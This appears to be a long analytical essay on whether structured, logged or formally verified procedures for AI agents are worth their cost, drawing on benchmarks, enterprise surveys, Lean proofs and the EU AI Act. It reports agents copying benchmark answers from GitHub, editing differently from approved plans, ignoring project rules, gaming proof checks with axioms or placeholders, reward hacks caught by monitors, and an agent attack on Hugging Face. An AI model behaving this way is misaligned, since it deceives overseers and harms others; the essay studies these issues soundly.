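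A simple scaffold can even be easier to audit than an elaborate one, since mini-SWE-agent's record is one continuous list of thoughts and commands. But it lacks control over what those commands do. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds for *Harness Engineering* and found that mini-SWE-agent's only safety measures were limits on cost and number of steps. Codex CLI, by contrast, has a set of policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that restricts what programs can reach. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the large scaffolds differ from the small one mainly in safety, error recovery and cost control, and hardly at all in whether they finish the task. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks does not measure those differences.

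Success rates can also hide misconduct. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The original score counted all 351 as successes, but only 237 remained successes when GitHub was blocked. A model inside a pipeline like Agentless has no command line to search for the answer, so a comparison that counted copied solutions would have made the free agent look better than it was.

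*FlowPlan* (2026) is one of very few studies that measure whether the record of a coding agent's work is reliable. Its agents study a simplified graph of the function they mean to change, and record a repair plan before editing the code. In 91% of sessions where an agent recorded a plan, its edit followed the plan. In the other 9%, a reviewer who approved the plan in advance would have received a different edit.

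A plan could be wrong even if the agent followed it. On two of the three benchmarks, between 40% and 59% of the plans described a different change from the one in the reference repair, though some of those may have been valid alternatives. A reviewer would still have to judge whether each plan was sound, and the study did not test how well people can do that.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the cost of a fixed order, researchers would need to hold the model, tools, prompts and token budget constant, and have every agent keep the same short record of its work. Only control over the next step should vary:

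- **Free:** the agent chooses its own order.
- **Advised:** the prompt recommends an order, such as locate, reproduce, patch and validate, and the agent may ignore it.
- **Enforced:** the scaffold makes each stage available only when the previous one is finished.
- **Enforced with return:** the agent may also go back to an earlier stage if it records a reason.

The difference in performance between the free and enforced agents would show how much the fixed order lowers performance, and the last condition would show how much of that loss comes from not being able to go back. The experiment should also measure the benefits of the fixed order. Researchers could plant mistakes in the work and record how often and how quickly reviewers find them under each condition.

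Such an experiment is feasible. With one run per task on 642 tasks, Dan and colleagues could estimate the difference between two scaffolds for GLM-5.3 to within about 2 points. Harder tasks would need more runs but would be better, because a performance loss is hard to detect when the model solves nearly every task.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) examined whether coding agents follow the order their prompts recommend, which is the same four-stage sequence. Compliance varied between models, and agents often skipped reproducing the bug when the report made its location obvious. They followed the order more closely on bugs they repaired than on bugs they failed to repair. This is only a correlation. A difficult bug could cause an agent both to depart from the order and to fail, so forcing it to comply might not have led to a repair.

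*Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (2026) directly compares a fixed graph with a more flexible workflow, using the same model and the same stages of a chip-design task. The fixed version used fewer tokens and finished sooner, but this result comes from one reported run on one task. The run also went smoothly, so it did not test the unexpected situations in which a fixed order is most likely to fail.

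*Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which adds phases, shared memory and other tools to mini-SWE-agent, already has the parts needed for a proper test. Its scaffold enforces some of its rules mechanically and leaves others to the prompt, and the record can be checked afterwards. Running it with the phases enforced, then only advised, then removed, while keeping the memory and tools, would supply three of the four conditions.

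## Structured workflows in companies

Companies that use AI agents mostly have them follow steps set in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 such agents in detail and found that 16 used a structured workflow. It is the best available evidence of what companies choose, but it can't show how much performance they give up by using structured workflows.

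Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the engineers behind each of the 20 agents. Fourteen agents were in full production and six were in pilots with real users. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many results rest on fewer than 86 answers.

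Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said fewer than ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Longer runs were more common when the researchers included prototypes and research systems. Even a random sample of this size would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 points, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and at events for agent developers.

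An agent that picks eight steps for itself and then asks for approval counts toward the 68%, although nobody fixed the order of its steps. Even in the structured workflows, the agent usually decided how to carry out each step. Only one of the 20 agents explored without a structured workflow. It moved code to a different version of the data-processing system Spark, working in a sandbox where automatic tests checked the result before it reached production.

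### An insurance agent with three checks

One of the 16 structured agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The developers set the order of these steps and the purpose of each, and the agent works out how to complete them.

Suppose a clinician requests a knee scan and the agent wrongly reports that the policy excludes it. A nurse who doubts the answer can go straight to the coverage check. But if the medical records showed the patient needed a different scan, an agent following a strictly fixed sequence could not go back to look up its coverage. Agentless has the same limitation.

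A second model rates its confidence in each response. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The company needs these checks because it has no quick way to test whether the agent was right, unlike in coding, where failed tests often reveal an agent's mistakes within minutes. The company learns of a mistake when it loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

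Extra computation matters little to most of these companies. Among survey respondents who gave a limit on response time or said they had none, two-thirds could accept minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than their staff, and that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of an expert's time. A fixed workflow could still hurt these companies by making agents less accurate or causing them to miss strategies, but the study measured neither effect.

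### Why popularity does not measure cost

The engineers said they chose structured workflows to keep the agent controllable and to let experts check its work. Many had also turned an existing business process into a workflow, so the order of steps predated the agent. They limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and long runs caused delays.

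Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for control. But 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent, and only 39% of survey respondents had compared theirs with ordinary software or with people doing the same job. Those comparisons don't show how the agent would have performed without constraints.

Companies may choose structured workflows because agents perform better with them. Reliability was the main difficulty reported in both the interviews and the survey, and a workflow that keeps an agent from building on an early mistake could raise its success rate. The workflow would then improve performance, so "trading capability for control" would be the wrong description.

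Workflows may also be easier to defend, because a manager who has to explain a refused claim can point to the check that led to the refusal. LaPosta's *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* proposes that companies measure this benefit by the time it takes to explain and reverse a decision after an incident, but reports no results. The survey provides little evidence that defensibility was the main motive. Asked for their biggest challenge, 38% of respondents put technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency and governance. However, only 29 people answered this question, and most survey respondents were engineers, who might rank the challenges differently from their companies' lawyers.

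Or the models of the time may have been too weak to work without a fixed order of steps. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now well behind the best. On coding benchmarks, fixed pipelines lost most of their early lead as models improved, and the same may have happened in business tasks. Companies might be slow to notice, and could keep a workflow long after models stop needing it. Engineers told the researchers that a newer model can break prompts and workflows built around an older one, and one team kept old models running for this reason.

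The share of deployed agents that use workflows isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. If 80 of every 100 projects start as fixed workflows, and half the projects of each kind reach production, then 80% of deployed agents will be fixed workflows even though neither kind is more likely to succeed.

A company would learn more by measuring what the agent and its reviewers achieve together than by measuring the agent's accuracy alone. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for 16 agent systems on 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to bring the combined system up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A fixed workflow that slightly lowers an agent's accuracy could likewise reduce the number of reviews needed if it makes the agent's mistakes easier to pick out. Nobody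 seems to have tested this by comparing the same agent with and without a fixed workflow.

### Newer surveys and usage data

More recent surveys confirm that people still check most agents, but the surveys don't distinguish agents that follow fixed workflows from those that choose their own steps. According to Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, and that 45% of respondents have difficulty defining when an agent needs approval. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a survey of over 500 technical leaders in the United States, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work. This figure doesn't show whether developers or the agents chose the stages. All three companies sell products for building or monitoring agents, so they have an interest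 in the results.

Usage records are better evidence of how much freedom people give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other agents that customers built on its models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

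New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

The longest stretches grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. From this, Anthropic infers that its models can handle more freedom than people give them. If so, some of the restrictions described in the 2025 interviews may have reflected caution more than tested weaknesses. But Anthropic profits from longer runs, and half of the tool calls in its data come from software engineering, where tests catch many mistakes. An insurer whose errors surface months later has more reason to be cautious.

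### Short and detailed instructions for a financial assistant

Two benchmarks directly compare more and less structured agents on professional work. The first, from *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), simulates an office with a document store, a customer database, a chat system and a task tracker. An agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, did 12 tasks under two sets of instructions. The high-autonomy instructions were brief and mostly described the desired result, while the low-autonomy instructions also specified how to reach it.

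| | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

In one task, the agent had to compare the beneficiaries' shares of a trust in the customer database with those in the trust deed. The brief version named the documents and the columns of the output file. The detailed version listed five steps, told the agent to read local copies of the files, added a column for the difference and required it to upload the result. The agent's score rose from 25% to 75%.

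Low autonomy raised the agent's checkpoint score by 20 points. But the detailed instructions gave the agent information as well as the order of steps to follow. Across the tasks, this information included file locations, calculation methods and exact output formats, some of which the automatic grader checked.

File locations probably mattered most. Four tasks account for the whole net gain of ten checkpoints, and in all four the agent with brief instructions had trouble reaching its data. In one task, adding up a client's assets, it never opened the three files it needed and passed one of five checkpoints. With detailed instructions it passed all five. Milsom had put copies of the files in the agent's workspace in both conditions, but only the detailed instructions told the agent to use them.

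The average score on the three tasks that required coordination across several systems was about 35% with or without detailed instructions. The agent kept failing to send messages or update other systems even when it knew the right steps.

The agent could also ignore the listed steps, because the software didn't enforce them. To isolate the effect of the procedure, Milsom would have had to give both versions the same file locations, methods and formats, and list the steps in only one. The test would also have needed more tasks, because a rise from two completed tasks to four could easily be due to chance.

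### A specialised workflow for structural engineers

The second benchmark produced a much larger difference. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that takes requests such as analysing a steel frame. The agent models the frame's members, supports and loads, then validates the model, runs a solver and writes a report. Each stage has to use the recorded output of earlier stages rather than reconstruct it from the conversation. An engineer who doubts a force in the report can trace it back to the model that produced it.

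Qin and colleagues tested nine language models on 50 standard tasks, three times each. With the full specialised workflow, the models succeeded in 82.9% of attempts. With only generic engineering guidance and the guidance for the requested analysis, they succeeded in 22.0%.

These conditions differed in four ways: how the system matched a request to a specialised skill, what the agent knew about that type of structure, which outputs it expected at each stage, and what guidance it had on validation. Qin and colleagues therefore don't attribute the 60.9-point gap to any one of them. The agent with generic guidance produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but matched the reference model in only 25.0%. Matching allowed no extra or missing members, so a sound model that divided a beam differently could fail. The specialised guidance may have helped partly by steering agents towards the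 reference's conventions.

A further test comes closer to separating guidance from control. The researchers replaced their system's control software with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent loop, and kept the same engineering tools. With the model GLM-5.2, the results on the standard tasks were:

| Control software | Specialised guidance | Generic guidance | Average time with specialised guidance |
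|---|---|---|---|
| StructureClaw | 97.3% | 36.7% | 196 seconds |
| OpenClaw | 96.7% | 36.7% | 382 seconds |

Specialised guidance added about 60 points under either program, while the choice of program changed the result by one success in 150 attempts. As in the financial tasks, the agent seems to have benefited from what it was told about the work and hardly at all from having less freedom. However, the specialised software halved the time, so here the structure saved computation without measurably lowering accuracy.

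The test covered only one model on these tasks. StructureClaw also lets the model choose which tool to use next, subject to rules about what each tool needs, so it is not strictly a fixed workflow. The comparison is therefore better evidence that an agent can leave a traceable record with little loss of performance than that a fixed order is harmless.

### A test gate that caught nothing new

A procedure can also add a lot of work without making anything safer. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, software developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a check for coding agents and later removing it. The agents had been reading the project's written rules, acknowledging them and breaking them anyway. Meiklejohn therefore required every proposed change to come with a permit file stating which parts of the code the change could touch, how risky it was and which tests would show that it worked. Riskier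 changes also needed a proof file with the results of those tests. An automatic gate blocked any change whose files were missing or didn't match.

In the last hundred runs, about a week of work, the gate blocked four changes, all because of failed tests. The project's ordinary test jobs, which ran on every change, also failed each time. The gate never blocked a change for touching code outside its permit or for breaking a rule about risk.

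The proof requirement created more work as changes became more frequent. Each proof was valid only for one exact state of the code, so whenever another change was merged into the main version, an agent updating its branch had to rerun all the tests and produce a new proof. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times on one branch. The ordinary jobs then repeated the same tests.

The cost can grow faster than the number of changes. Suppose *n* branches are open at once and merge one at a time, and the remaining branches update after every merge. The first merge invalidates *n* − 1 proofs, the next *n* − 2, and so on:

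repeated proofs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Five branches need 10 repeated proofs, and ten branches need 45. Doubling the work more than quadruples the repetition.

Meiklejohn's count may understate what the gate achieved. A copy of the check also ran on the agent's side before each submission and could have stopped violations before they reached the gate. Having to write permits may also have made agents keep to them. One week on one project is also too short to rule out rare violations. These possibilities still don't justify repeating the tests, because the ordinary jobs already ran them. A faster version of the gate could have dropped the proofs and kept the limits on which code a change may touch, which take almost no time to check. Meiklejohn still thinks agents should declare the scope, risk and evidence for a change, but hasn't found a way to keep the evidence current without repeating the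 tests.

### Records and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will soon require some companies to keep records, whether or not doing so is worthwhile. The requirement covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article prescribes specific contents only for certain biometric systems, which must log, among other things, who verified each result. According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use a high-risk system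 must keep its logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including by disregarding its output or stopping it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties for stand-alone systems.

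Neither article requires a fixed order of steps. An agent that chooses its own steps can still log every tool call, and the signed records that Nian and colleagues tested added only milliseconds to each call. Companies that adopt fixed workflows to comply with the Act may therefore be giving up more performance than the logging rules require, although a fixed workflow could still make oversight easier.

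Oversight is likely to be a greater burden than logging because it takes people's time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. But an approval is weak evidence that someone checked the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current forms of oversight can weaken the overseer's ability to judge. The survey finding that a person intervenes within ten steps is also weak evidence of effective checking, since it counts interventions rather than the mistakes they catch.

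Ordinary logs can't settle that doubt. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the insurance example, such a log could show that a nurse approved a request, but not whether she had read the coverage check. If regulators take the same view, companies will also have to record some of what reviewers do, and a faster or more capable agent won't reduce that extra work.

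## Formal proofs as a check on the finished work

For some tasks, developers can check an agent's result instead of using logs, approvals and fixed steps to check how it worked. The agent can use any method, but it must deliver a formal proof that its result is correct, in a language precise enough for a small program to verify every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well because a hallucinated step does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent tries again.

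A proof checker applies fixed rules, so a persuasive style can't help a wrong proof pass. OpenAI's prover-verifier game, by contrast, used a small learned verifier to check maths solutions.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. This two-line example proves that if *n* is less than 10, then *n* + 5 is less than 15:

```
theorem add_five (n : Nat) (h : n < 10) : n + 5 < 15 :=
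  Nat.add_lt_add_right h 5
```

The first line states that *n* + 5 < 15 for any whole number *n*, given a proof *h* that *n* < 10. The second line proves this with a library theorem that lets us add the same number to both sides of an inequality. Applied to *h* and 5, the theorem gives *n* + 5 < 10 + 5. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, calculates that 10 + 5 is 15 and confirms that the proof matches the statement. If the agent had written 6 in the second line, that line would have proved *n* + 6 < 16, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

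Long proofs work the same way, with each theorem relying on axioms and on theorems that the kernel has already accepted. An agent could still cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or by leaving a placeholder where a proof should be, so evaluators also check which axioms the proof uses and compare the theorem's statement with a trusted copy.

Formal proofs leave people with much less to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor executes instructions.

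### How long formal proofs are

A formal proof has to include every obvious step that a proof for human readers skips. It may also have to include proofs of earlier results that nobody has formalised yet. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, even experts often take ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it by hand.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio for CompCert, a verified compiler, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives one for seL4, the core of an operating system. The company Axiom Math has published figures for two very large bodies of mathematics in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) and *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

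| Work | Original | Formal proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiler code | – | 8 lines per line |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 lines per line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines | 2,900 lines per page |
| Stacks Project (algebraic geometry) | About 7,500 pages | 16 million lines | 2,100 lines per page |

If a printed page holds about 40 lines, the two mathematical proofs are roughly 50 to 70 times as long as the originals.

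The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. It had to cover both Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 and thousands of pages of earlier work on which he relied, so the ratio of about 100,000 lines per page of Wiles's proof is misleadingly high.

Checking takes longer too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he compiled the proof and it passed. Compiling it on a 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, although the proof is only about five times as large.

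### What the proofs of 2026 cost

Verifying seL4 took experts 20 person-years, an average of about 10,000 lines of proof per person per year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions.

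Claude's goals for each library came from the library's existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The researchers automatically converted each test into a formal statement that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a crash, and Claude had to prove it. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

These proofs show less than seL4's, which establishes that the system does what its specification requires. A library proven never to crash can still give wrong answers. The effort needed for a proof has therefore fallen, but by less than a comparison of line counts would suggest.

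The best cost figures are for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. The estimate leaves out input tokens and staff time, but Anthropic also pays less than the public price for its own computation. On these figures, the proof took about 460 output tokens per line and cost about $10 for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems it uses.

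Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a proof of the same theorem. His plan was less ambitious in one respect, since it would have assumed results known by the 1980s without proving them. The grant also pays for work Anthropic didn't do, such as adding modern number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide to the proof for human readers.

The Fermat project comes close to a direct measurement of how much computation it takes to make a proof checkable. The theorem already had an accepted proof, and Buzzard was 99.9% sure that it was right, so almost all of the six billion tokens went towards making a known result checkable by machine. This adds very little confidence in a result that experts already trust.

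Formal proof was more useful for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, formalised the classification in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed changes. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong.

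Individuals can now formalise smaller proofs. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes in three days.

### Free agents still needed a plan

A proof checker doesn't require agents to work in a particular order, but the agents in both large mathematical projects had a structure to follow. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. The agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions to find theorems they could reuse. Axiom also gave its agents a blueprint at the start. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published it alongside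 the finished proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

This structure was meant to make the agents more effective. As a side benefit, it left a map that people can explore, but the proofs would have been just as valid without it.

Formal proof may also improve the search for new results. Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove them, because Claude can test its ideas with partial proofs. If so, this benefit offsets some of the computation used for formalization, though Anthropic gives no comparison with and without Lean.

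The requirement can still reduce performance when an agent finds a correct result that it can't prove. Suppose an agent submits repairs for 100 bugs, and 80 of them are correct, but it can prove only 60. If its developers accept only proved repairs, they lose 20 good ones. They also reject all 20 bad ones, provided the formal statements accurately describe a correct repair.

### Proving the wrong statement

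That condition is hard to meet. For the program that crashes on certain dates, an obvious specification is that the date parser never crashes on a valid date. But a parser that returns 1 January for every input satisfies this specification, and an agent could easily prove this. A better specification would also require that printing the parsed date gives back the original one. The kernel can't detect that the first specification leaves out this important requirement.

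Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 formal files (13%) that OpenAI released with its AI-written maths papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, even though all of those files had passed a machine check.

Specifications for security software can be wrong as well. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the company Cryspen, examined Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. According to Symbolic Software, the specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. The project's settings also made the proof tool accept that the code matched the specification without checking. A check could have exposed the mismatch, but a completed proof would only have shown that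 the code computed the same wrong function as the specification.

A proof also depends on a simplified description of the environment the program runs in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out that the 123-library proofs cover 239 entry points in a modelled environment that runs Linux on one type of processor. They don't cover the same library compiled for a different processor. In another case, ten agents built and verified a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that later testing found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The overflow was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover.

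Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the examples support it. In AlphaProof Code, for example, people guide the agent that writes specifications but not the agents that search for proofs.

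The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it takes only a few lines, which any mathematician can compare with the original. A specification for a large program may be thousands of lines long. People then have to audit the specification much as they would have audited the program, and they can miss errors there too.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines long. According to Novaknown, six proof checkers have accepted it, but nobody can explain why it works. Mathematicians can rely on the result, but they can't yet learn from the argument or judge whether its ideas would solve other problems.

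When a formal proof follows a published one, a reader who recognises a step still can't assume that the formal version means the same thing. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the Fermat proof with the papers it follows. The overall strategy was the same, but some intermediate theorems covered only the special case that the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of the differences was a mathematical error.

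Axiom's agents found the errors in the classification because they followed the published proof. If they had proved the theorem in a completely different way, they might never have noticed the faulty argument. Checking the result is therefore not enough when people plan to reuse the procedure.

Anthropic says that formal proofs should not replace explanations for human readers. A developer who needs both has to produce both, and the formal proof doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches it.

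### Work without a formal specification

Most of what companies ask agents to do has no formal specification. The insurance agent described earlier has to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and nobody has defined medical necessity precisely enough to prove that a treatment meets it. A proof could show that the agent added up the costs correctly or applied the right payment limit, but those are the easy parts of the job.

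Even software often lacks a precise definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) note that the manual for the programming language Python gives little detail on unusual cases. In practice, the behavior of its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. They had agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function. The work so far covers 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython.

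The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its memory. A crash is clearly a bug, but for stranger behaviour people still have to decide what the program should do, because a copy of it can only show what it does.

A formal proof, like a translated maths solution, doesn't show how the agent behaved. The kernel would accept a proof about the date parser even if the agent had stolen it from another company's server.

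Developers can also write formal rules for an agent's conduct, as CaMeLoT does when it checks an agent's plan before the plan runs. But checking rules about actions requires a plan or a log of those actions.

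## When the cost is worth paying

A company should pay for a legible procedure if the failures it helps people stop would have cost more than the procedure does. For an average task, that means

h × d × L > (s_free − s_legible) × V + k

The left side is the benefit. Serious failures happen at a rate of h per task, each causes a loss of L, and d is the added share of these failures that people catch in time because of the procedure. The right side is the cost. The success rate changes from s_free to s_legible, each success is worth V, and k is the added cost of computation and review.

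Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices (all the numbers here are invented). It handles 80% of invoices correctly when working freely and 76% when following a legible procedure. Each success is worth $50, and the procedure adds $1 of computation and review per invoice, so the procedure costs 0.04 × $50 + $1 = $3 per invoice. One invoice in 2,000 goes seriously wrong, for instance because the agent pays a fraudster, and the procedure lets people stop half of these payments. It therefore prevents one serious loss per 4,000 invoices, which is worth more than $3 per invoice if the average loss exceeds $12,000.

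If the agent's records are often unfaithful, reviewers might stop only a tenth of the bad payments. With d at 0.1, the threshold rises to $60,000. A company that typically loses $50,000 to a bad payment should therefore use the procedure only if the agent's records are good.

Because d is only the added share, it depends on what other checks already catch. Meiklejohn's test gate blocked only changes that the ordinary tests also blocked, so its d was close to zero and even a very large L would not have justified the repeated tests. In OpenAI's programming experiment, the monitor caught 60% of the known hacks from actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The d for readable reasoning was therefore 0.35, provided someone acted on the alarm before harm occurred.

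V is the difference in value between a success and an ordinary failure. If staff spend $30 sorting out each invoice the agent gets wrong, V is $80, and the threshold rises from $12,000 to $16,800. If the procedure raises the success rate to 84%, it saves $1 per invoice, so the company should adopt it even if it never catches anything.

### Losses too rare to measure

The rule is much harder to use for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If L is $100 billion and the other invented numbers stay the same, the procedure pays for itself when the rate of such failures is above about one in 17 billion tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, a developer would need about 50 billion tasks without a catastrophe, and it would probably have switched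 to a different model by then.

Past incidents don't help much in estimating L either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), points out that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a possible value for L, but Amodei doesn't give a probability.

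Small changes in the guess for h can therefore justify almost any decision. If L is $100 billion and d is 0.5, an h of one in a billion makes the procedure worth $50 per task, and an h of one in a trillion makes it worth 5 cents. I don't know of any evidence that could distinguish these rates.

A developer can still compare safeguards against the same catastrophe without knowing h or L, because both cancel out. Suppose the procedure costs $3 per task and stops half of these catastrophes, while cutting off the agent's internet access costs 50 cents per task in lost successes and stops 40%. The developer should cut off access first. If the two safeguards work independently, adding the procedure would then stop half of the remaining 60%, so its d falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A developer can also reserve expensive procedures for agents that hold passwords, run unsupervised for days or can reach other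 companies' systems.

The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the procedure would bear the whole loss. Suppose a bad payment costs $20,000, of which the agent's maker would pay $5,000 and the customer the rest. The procedure is worth its cost overall because the loss exceeds the $12,000 threshold, but the maker saves money by leaving it out. Liability law can make the maker bear more of the loss. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), proposes that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. It isn't enough for the largest losses, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

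### The costs that competitors punish

Leike's 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* helps explain why companies resist some of these taxes more than others. The performance tax is lower scores, or the extra computation needed to make up for them. The development tax is the money and effort spent making the model behave as intended, including researchers' time and human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready.

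A performance tax is a serious competitive disadvantage because it affects customers on every task and they can easily switch to another company's model. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. As an example, he notes that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though he acknowledges that they differed in other ways too. Customers probably notice a higher price or a slower answer immediately, but they would need hundreds of tasks to detect a 4-point drop in accuracy.

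Customers don't see a development tax directly, and a company can spread it over everything it sells. A workflow that costs $200,000 to build adds 20 cents per task over a million tasks but $20 over 10,000, which favours large companies. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He expected most of that work to cost about the same for a model ten times larger. Spreading a one-time cost also favours procedures that take a lot of work to set up and little afterwards, such as CaMeL, whose planner needs tool descriptions.

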